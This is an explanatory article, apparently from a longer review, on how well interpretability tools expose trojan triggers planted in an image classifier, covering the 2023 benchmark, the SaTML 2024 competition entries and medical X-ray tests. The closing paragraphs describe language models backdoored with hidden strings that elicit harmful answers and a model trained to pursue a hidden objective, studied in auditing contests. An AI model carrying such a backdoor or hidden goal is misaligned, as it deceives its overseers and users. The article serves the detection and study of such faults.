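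A single correlation over all 108 rates would be misleading, because some triggers were easier than others for every method. A model that gave all nine methods the average human rate for each trigger would reach a correlation of 0.44 without distinguishing between the methods. Researchers should check separately for each trojan whether the methods that work best for people also work best for the model. A general bias toward "sandwich" may barely distort the ranking if it raises every method's score equally. A bias toward photographic images would distort it more, because it would raise the scores of the methods that use a generator.

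Wrong answers matter as well. If 80% of people mistake a fork for a bowl, a good substitute should usually make the same mistake. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends Cohen's kappa for measuring whether two people interpret an explanation in the same way, and the same statistic works for a person and a model:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which they agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 60% of questions and chance agreement is 12.5%, kappa is 0.54. Calculating kappa for the trojan test would require the individual responses or a new survey.

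The model and the human judges should also see control images that reveal nothing about the trojan, such as random noise or images from a clean network. If the model chooses "sandwich" for 50% of the noise images and 60% of a method's images, the method has raised the rate by only 10 percentage points.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows how much such controls can change a result. The paper uses automated scores to compare two ways of translating a language model's weights into lists of words. The method that scored higher on the real weights also scored higher on randomly generated matrices, which contained nothing to interpret. Without that control, its advantage would have looked far greater than it was.

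A model may also find the answer without using the images. In the trojan survey, for example, a model could pick "fork" because it is the only piece of cutlery on the list. Researchers could check for this by giving the model the options without the images. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines similar structural shortcuts in data for evaluating automated explanations of language models. Newer models may also have been trained on the twelve triggers and their target classes, which have been public since 2023, so a fair test needs new, secret triggers.

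Even a model that passes these checks could become unreliable once developers tune their methods to raise its scores. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) warned in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, the preprint of the trojan study, that a measure often stops being useful when it becomes a target. The risk is greater here because several of these methods work by finding images that fool a network. If a developer optimized images for CLIP's confidence in "fork", the result could be speckle that scores 0.99 but that no person would recognize as a fork. Developers could use a model to compare early versions cheaply, but they would still need people to test the final version.

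## Repeating the test with new tools

The ResNet-50 in the 2023 study contained sixteen trojans, four of which the researchers had kept secret. From September 2023 to March 2024, they opened the network to outsiders in a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants could try to set a new record on the twelve published trojans, identify the secret triggers, or both.

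Each entrant submitted ten images or captions per trojan, along with the code that made them. MIT CSAIL offered $4,000 for the best entry that beat an average identification rate of 49%, the score from the survey that pooled the methods. The organisers rejected entries whose code could not reproduce the submitted images or captions, and entries that relied entirely on other people's software. They then surveyed 100 new participants about each accepted entry, with eight options per question as before.

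*Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) explains that entrants knew the twelve triggers and their target classes while they worked. They could therefore keep the settings that best revealed a known trigger, such as a fork. Casper and colleagues had the same advantage with their own methods in 2023, so the comparison between the old and new tools is reasonably fair. However, an engineer with an unfamiliar network could not tune a tool this way.

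Finding the secret triggers was a harder and more realistic test. Entrants knew the four target classes and that the triggers were natural features. They could use any method, but had only one guess per trojan. Everyone who guessed a trigger correctly shared a $1,000 prize for it.

### Three ways of making images

Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs entered a method called Prototype Generation, which puts very few constraints on the image, although the methods with strong constraints had done best in 2023. It adjusts pixels directly to activate the target neuron, while lightly penalizing fine detail and randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image. In the competition report by Casper and colleagues, Tagade and Rumbelow argue that strong constraints can produce images that look sensible but misrepresent what the network has learned. The spaghetti that RFLA-Gen produced for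 the fork trojan is arguably an example.

Prototype Generation also rewards the images in a set for differing from one another. Ideally, some of the images for "cicada" would show cicadas and others would show forks. But Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximizing the class score tended to hide the triggers, because the ordinary features of the class were stronger. They replaced the score with cosine similarity, which depends on the pattern of activations but not their strength. Ordinary features still tended to dominate, and Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledged that this could make the method hard to use for finding trojans on a large scale.

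Hayden Moore, David Shriver and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute entered Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion (FEUD), which has three stages:

1. A program optimizes an adversarial patch, with penalties for speckle and low contrast. The user supplies five pictures that show typical features of the target class, and the program also penalizes the patch for resembling these.
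2. A captioning tool based on CLIP describes the patch in words.
3. A diffusion model, a kind of image generator that builds up a picture by removing noise in steps, redraws the patch to fit the caption.

The captions that Moore and Shriver published show how recognizable each trigger was after the first two stages. The captions for the clownfish, green star, fork and donut name the trigger. The smiley is described as "a yellow object with a face on it", the sandwich as a hamburger, and the strawberry as a piece of fruit with a bite taken out. The apple is the only one of the eight patch and natural feature triggers that can't be recognized from its caption, which describes someone holding a blue and green object.

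All four style captions missed the trigger. The jaguar trojan's target class is the vizsla, a breed of dog, and its caption describes a dog standing in the grass. The patch probably drifted towards the target class despite the penalty.

Casper and colleagues considered FEUD's images the most realistic in the competition. This makes them easy to recognise, but a wrong caption can produce a convincing picture of the wrong object, because the diffusion model works from the patch and the caption without using the trojaned network. Pasting the finished picture into some photographs and checking whether the network still classified them as the target class would catch many such errors, but the published description doesn't include this step. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet the Trojan-Hunting SEI Researchers Improving Computer Vision*, an interview with the two researchers, Shriver called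 the method "still very experimental".

Jieun Yun and five colleagues at UNIST, a Korean university, modified RFLA-Gen to create RFLA-Gen2. Like the original, RFLA-Gen2 retrains BigGAN. It penalizes patches that resemble the target class, and its main addition is a comparison with a clean network.

Yun and colleagues reasoned that planting a trojan may affect how a network labels classes that look like the trigger. A network that has learned to label spoons "lawn mower" may begin to confuse ladles with lawn mowers, which a clean network would not do. The program looks for classes that the trojaned network confuses with the target class in this way. For natural-feature triggers, it then checks whether the network assigns the generated patch to one of those classes. This check would pass a patch that the network classifies as a ladle but would probably reject one that only exploits an unrelated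 weakness.

They also picked the most effective patches from several training runs, so that one bad run would not ruin every image for a trojan.

### Testing words instead of making images

Angus Nicolson's entry, TextCAVs, produces words instead of images, ranked by how strongly the network associates them with a class. It builds on a 2018 technique by Been Kim and colleagues, which represents a concept as a direction in the network's activations and measures how much moving in that direction raises a class score.

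Kim's technique needs example photographs of every concept, which are expensive in medicine because experts have to label them. In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) instead get each concept's direction from its name, using CLIP's shared embeddings for pictures and text.

CLIP's embeddings and the ResNet-50's activations are lists of different lengths, so the researchers train two linear conversions. One, h, turns a CLIP embedding into activations, and the other, g, does the reverse. For a photograph with CLIP embedding u and penultimate-layer activations a, they minimize

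‖h(u) − a‖² + ‖g(a) − u‖².

A word has a CLIP embedding t, but nobody can feed a word to the ResNet-50 to find out what activations it should have. The researchers therefore add terms that penalize changes after a round trip, including

‖g(h(t)) − t‖.

This term is small if converting the word's embedding to activations and back returns roughly the same embedding.

After training, the vector for "fork" is v = h(t). The penultimate layer feeds each class score through a simple weighted sum, so the sensitivity of the class to the concept is

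S = Σ wⱼvⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of neuron j for that class. Testing another word takes one run of CLIP's text network and a few multiplications, and requires no photographs.

In an invented network with three neurons in its penultimate layer, the vector for "insect" is (0.9, 0, 0.3) and the vector for "fork" is (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). The weights for "cicada" are (2, 1.5, 0.1) in the trojaned version and (2, 0.1, 0.1) in a clean one. For simplicity, the concept vectors are the same in both.

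| Concept | Trojaned network | Clean network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect | 1.83 | 1.83 | 0 |
| Fork | 1.57 | 0.31 | 1.26 |

When words are ranked by sensitivity in the trojaned network alone, "insect" comes first, and an engineer learns nothing new. Ranking them by the difference puts "fork" first. This step matters because an ordinary network can also be highly sensitive to words related to the class. In a test on an ordinary ResNet-50, the words with the highest sensitivity for "bullfrog" included "green frog", "western toad" and "snapping turtle".

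Nicolson got candidate words by asking a language model for each ImageNet class's visual parts, the broader categories it belongs to and things commonly seen around it. A filter removed near-synonyms and anything longer than two words. For each trojan, survey participants saw the five words with the largest difference in sensitivity and no images.

The automated version picks its five words from the list, so it cannot pick "fork" if the language model never mentions forks when asked about any of the 1,000 classes. An image-making method has no such list, although a generator is also limited in what it can draw.

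### How the new methods scored

RFLA-Gen2 won with a record average, above the previous best of 49%. FEUD came second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth. TextCAVs averaged 29%, the same as the mean of the nine methods in 2023, so Prototype Generation averaged no more than 29%.

Nicolson also gives TextCAVs' rate for each of the twelve trojans, ranging from 0.08 to 0.74. If these follow the order in which the competition lists the trojans, they average 0.20 for patches, 0.19 for styles and 0.50 for natural features. This fits Nicolson's remark that the method did better on natural features, but three of the 2023 methods averaged at least 0.71 on the same four natural-feature trojans.

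The new record is less of an advance than it may seem, because a single trigger can decide it. The original RFLA-Gen averaged 0.42 and scored 0.01 on the fork. If a later version had matched RFLA-Perturb's rate of 0.98 on the fork and changed nothing else, it would have averaged 0.50 and beaten the record. Choosing among several training runs could plausibly fix such a failure. That is a real improvement for a user, but it may be little evidence of how the method would do on twelve new trojans.

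The win partly addresses the concern about researchers ranking their own inventions. A team from another university got good results with a generator-based method, so such methods do not depend on their inventors' private know-how. However, Casper and colleagues had still chosen the triggers and answer options.

In the competition report, Casper and colleagues conclude that people can find patches and natural features with existing tools, but that style triggers "remain elusive". Switching from images to words did not help much, even though a texture such as wood grain is easy to name. The challenge with the secret triggers adds no evidence about styles because all four triggers were natural features. Nicolson thought that TextCAVs would probably have missed secret style triggers even after a long search.

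### The four secret triggers

The organisers revealed the secret triggers after the competition. A fifth entrant, Hieu Minh "Jord" Nguyen, used the existing SNAFUE method and took part only in this challenge.

| Secret trigger | Target class | Success rate | Correct entries | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | All five | None |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | RFLA-Gen2, TextCAVs, Prototype Generation | Basket (FEUD), barrel (SNAFUE) |
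| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | RFLA-Gen2, TextCAVs, FEUD, Prototype Generation | White dog (SNAFUE) |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | RFLA-Gen2, TextCAVs, FEUD | Christmas tree (Prototype Generation), boxing gloves (SNAFUE) |

RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs each identified all four triggers, FEUD and Prototype Generation three each, and SNAFUE one. In total, 15 of the 20 answers were correct, with no list of options to choose from. Someone guessing everyday objects at random would almost never be right, so this result gives better evidence that such tools can expose an unknown trigger than the surveys did.

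The secret trojans were also weaker than the published ones, working on 28.5% of photographs on average, compared with 37.4% for the four published natural features. The chair trojan was the weakest of all sixteen, but four of the five entrants found it. Only three found the potted plant, the strongest of the four secret trojans. With so few cases, the lack of a link between a trojan's strength and its discovery is weak evidence, but it suggests that these methods can reveal a trojan that fails on most photographs.

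Survey participants who read the words produced by TextCAVs chose the right trigger 29% of the time, but its inventor, Nicolson, used it to find every secret trigger. The secret triggers were of the type that suited TextCAVs best, but Nicolson also worked differently from the survey participants. Nicolson looked through the language model's list for words that seemed out of place for the class, then tested whether the network was also sensitive to related words. A suspicious result for "cutlery", for instance, could lead to tests of "fork", "knife" and "spoon".

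The survey participants had only their five words and couldn't ask a follow-up question, so this kind of survey can seriously underestimate a tool designed for repeated use by a specialist. It is hard to say how much of the difference came from the interaction and how much from Nicolson's expertise, because no other specialist tried the same tool on the secret triggers.

Because the test was not multiple choice, the organisers had to decide which answers were close enough. They accepted "wooden spoon" for the spoon. For the potted plant, they accepted "flowerpot" but not "Christmas tree". These decisions seem reasonable, but a Christmas tree is also a plant and often stands in a pot, so an engineer who tested Christmas trees on the network might have found the right answer next.

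SNAFUE's low score may partly come from its filter, which can discard pictures of the trigger. For the potted plant, the filter would remove at least the 40% of photographs that set off the trojan. We can't tell from Nguyen's guesses whether this happened.

### Whether a clean network made the difference

RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs, which both had perfect scores, also both compare the trojaned network with a clean one, according to the competition report. The report describes no such comparison for the other three entries. Using a clean network might explain the difference in scores.

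The scores alone can't show that using a clean network helped. If it made no difference, there would still be a one in ten chance that the two perfect scores went to the two entries that used one. The gap is also small, because FEUD and Prototype Generation each missed only one trigger. Equally good methods could easily have produced these results, since a method with an 85% chance of finding any given trigger would find all four about 52% of the time and exactly three about 37% of the time.

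Nicolson describes the clean network as a way to choose the five words for the survey automatically. Nicolson's account of the secret triggers describes the interactive search but does not mention the clean network. The comparison with the clean network may therefore have contributed little or nothing to one of the two perfect scores.

The wrong guesses provide a better argument. A barrel and a basket both look somewhat like a drum, and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. A clean network would probably associate these objects with the same classes, so subtracting its sensitivities should rank them lower and the carrot or the potted plant higher. This explains three of the five wrong guesses, but not the guess of a white dog for "coho salmon".

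Researchers could measure the clean network's effect directly by ranking TextCAVs' words with and without it for the same trojans and showing each list to a separate group of people. They would need many more than four trojans to detect a moderate difference.

Even if the comparison helps, not everyone can make it. An engineer who downloads a trustworthy network and trains it further on her own data can keep the original to compare against. If she downloads a network that someone has already tampered with, she has to find or train a clean one for the same classes. Finding one is easy for ImageNet, where many public networks are available, but may be impossible for a hospital's private X-rays.

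Comparison with a clean network is also less useful for finding accidental faults, such as the association between forks and food. If both networks learned that association from the same data, subtracting one network's sensitivity from the other's can hide it. The comparison is ideal for catching tampering because it reveals how the two networks differ.

A simpler option for someone with a clean network is to look through the ImageNet validation photographs that only the suspect network labels "lawn mower". If each secret trigger appears in about 33 validation photographs, as estimated earlier for forks, the trojaned network would mislabel roughly 8 photographs with spoons, 11 with carrots, 6 with chairs and 13 with potted plants.

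The two networks would also disagree about other photographs, but half a dozen unrelated scenes that each contain a chair would be a strong clue. The competition allowed this approach, and the results would have been a useful baseline for the entries.

### Later tests of the same kind

Nicolson and colleagues then tried TextCAVs on a fault closer to the hospital-tag problem. They trained one network on a large public collection of chest X-rays. They trained a second after removing every patient who had atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung, but no medical device such as a tube or pacemaker. Every remaining case of atelectasis came with a device, so the second network could learn to recognise the device instead of the disease.

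They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by each network's sensitivity and labelled the top 50 for atelectasis. For the biased network, 44 of the 50 mentioned devices, compared with 13 for the ordinary one. Only 4% of the biased network's sentences were related to atelectasis, compared with 56% of the ordinary network's. The biased network's five highest-ranked sentences were all about devices, so an engineer might have become suspicious even without a clean network for comparison.

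An ordinary accuracy test could have missed the fault. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the biased network scored 0.68 for atelectasis on normal test X-rays and 0.81 on a test set with the same bias. A hospital that collected its test data the same way as its training data would have seen the higher score.

The 13 device sentences in the ordinary network are harder to interpret. That network may also have relied on tubes to some extent, since patients with collapsed lungs often have them. But Nicolson and colleagues note that odd sentences can come from errors in converting between CLIP and the network, or from noise in the gradients. They could not tell which explanation was right, because this network had no planted bias to check the sentences against. They also labelled the sentences themselves and did not test whether other people could find the fault.

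More recent work also uses image generators to reconstruct triggers. Mirzaei (2025) argues in *DISTIL* that searching over pixels may find an unrelated weakness instead of the planted trigger. DISTIL restricts the search with a diffusion model guided by the suspect classifier, and it needs no training data. The diffusion model is used during the search, unlike FEUD's, which redraws a finished patch.

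Most trojan competitions have not asked entrants to describe the trigger. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a report on a European Space Agency contest, reviews several of them. The largest, TrojAI, ran from 2020 to 2024 and set 27 tasks covering image classifiers, language models and other systems. Its early rounds mainly asked whether a network contained a trojan. A program can mark yes-or-no answers for thousands of networks, which makes such contests much cheaper than surveys, but a correct "yes" doesn't tell an engineer what the trigger is. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites both the 2023 study and the SaTML competition.

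Researchers have also planted behaviours in language models and asked others to find them. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a second contest at SaTML 2024, in which entrants searched several language models for a hidden string of text that made otherwise safe models give harmful answers. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then had four teams investigate it without being told the objective. Three teams found it, using techniques that included interpretability tools, probing the model's behaviour and searching its training data. These teams could follow up their own suspicions, as Nicolson did with the secret triggers, so their success reflects their own skill as well as the quality of their tools.
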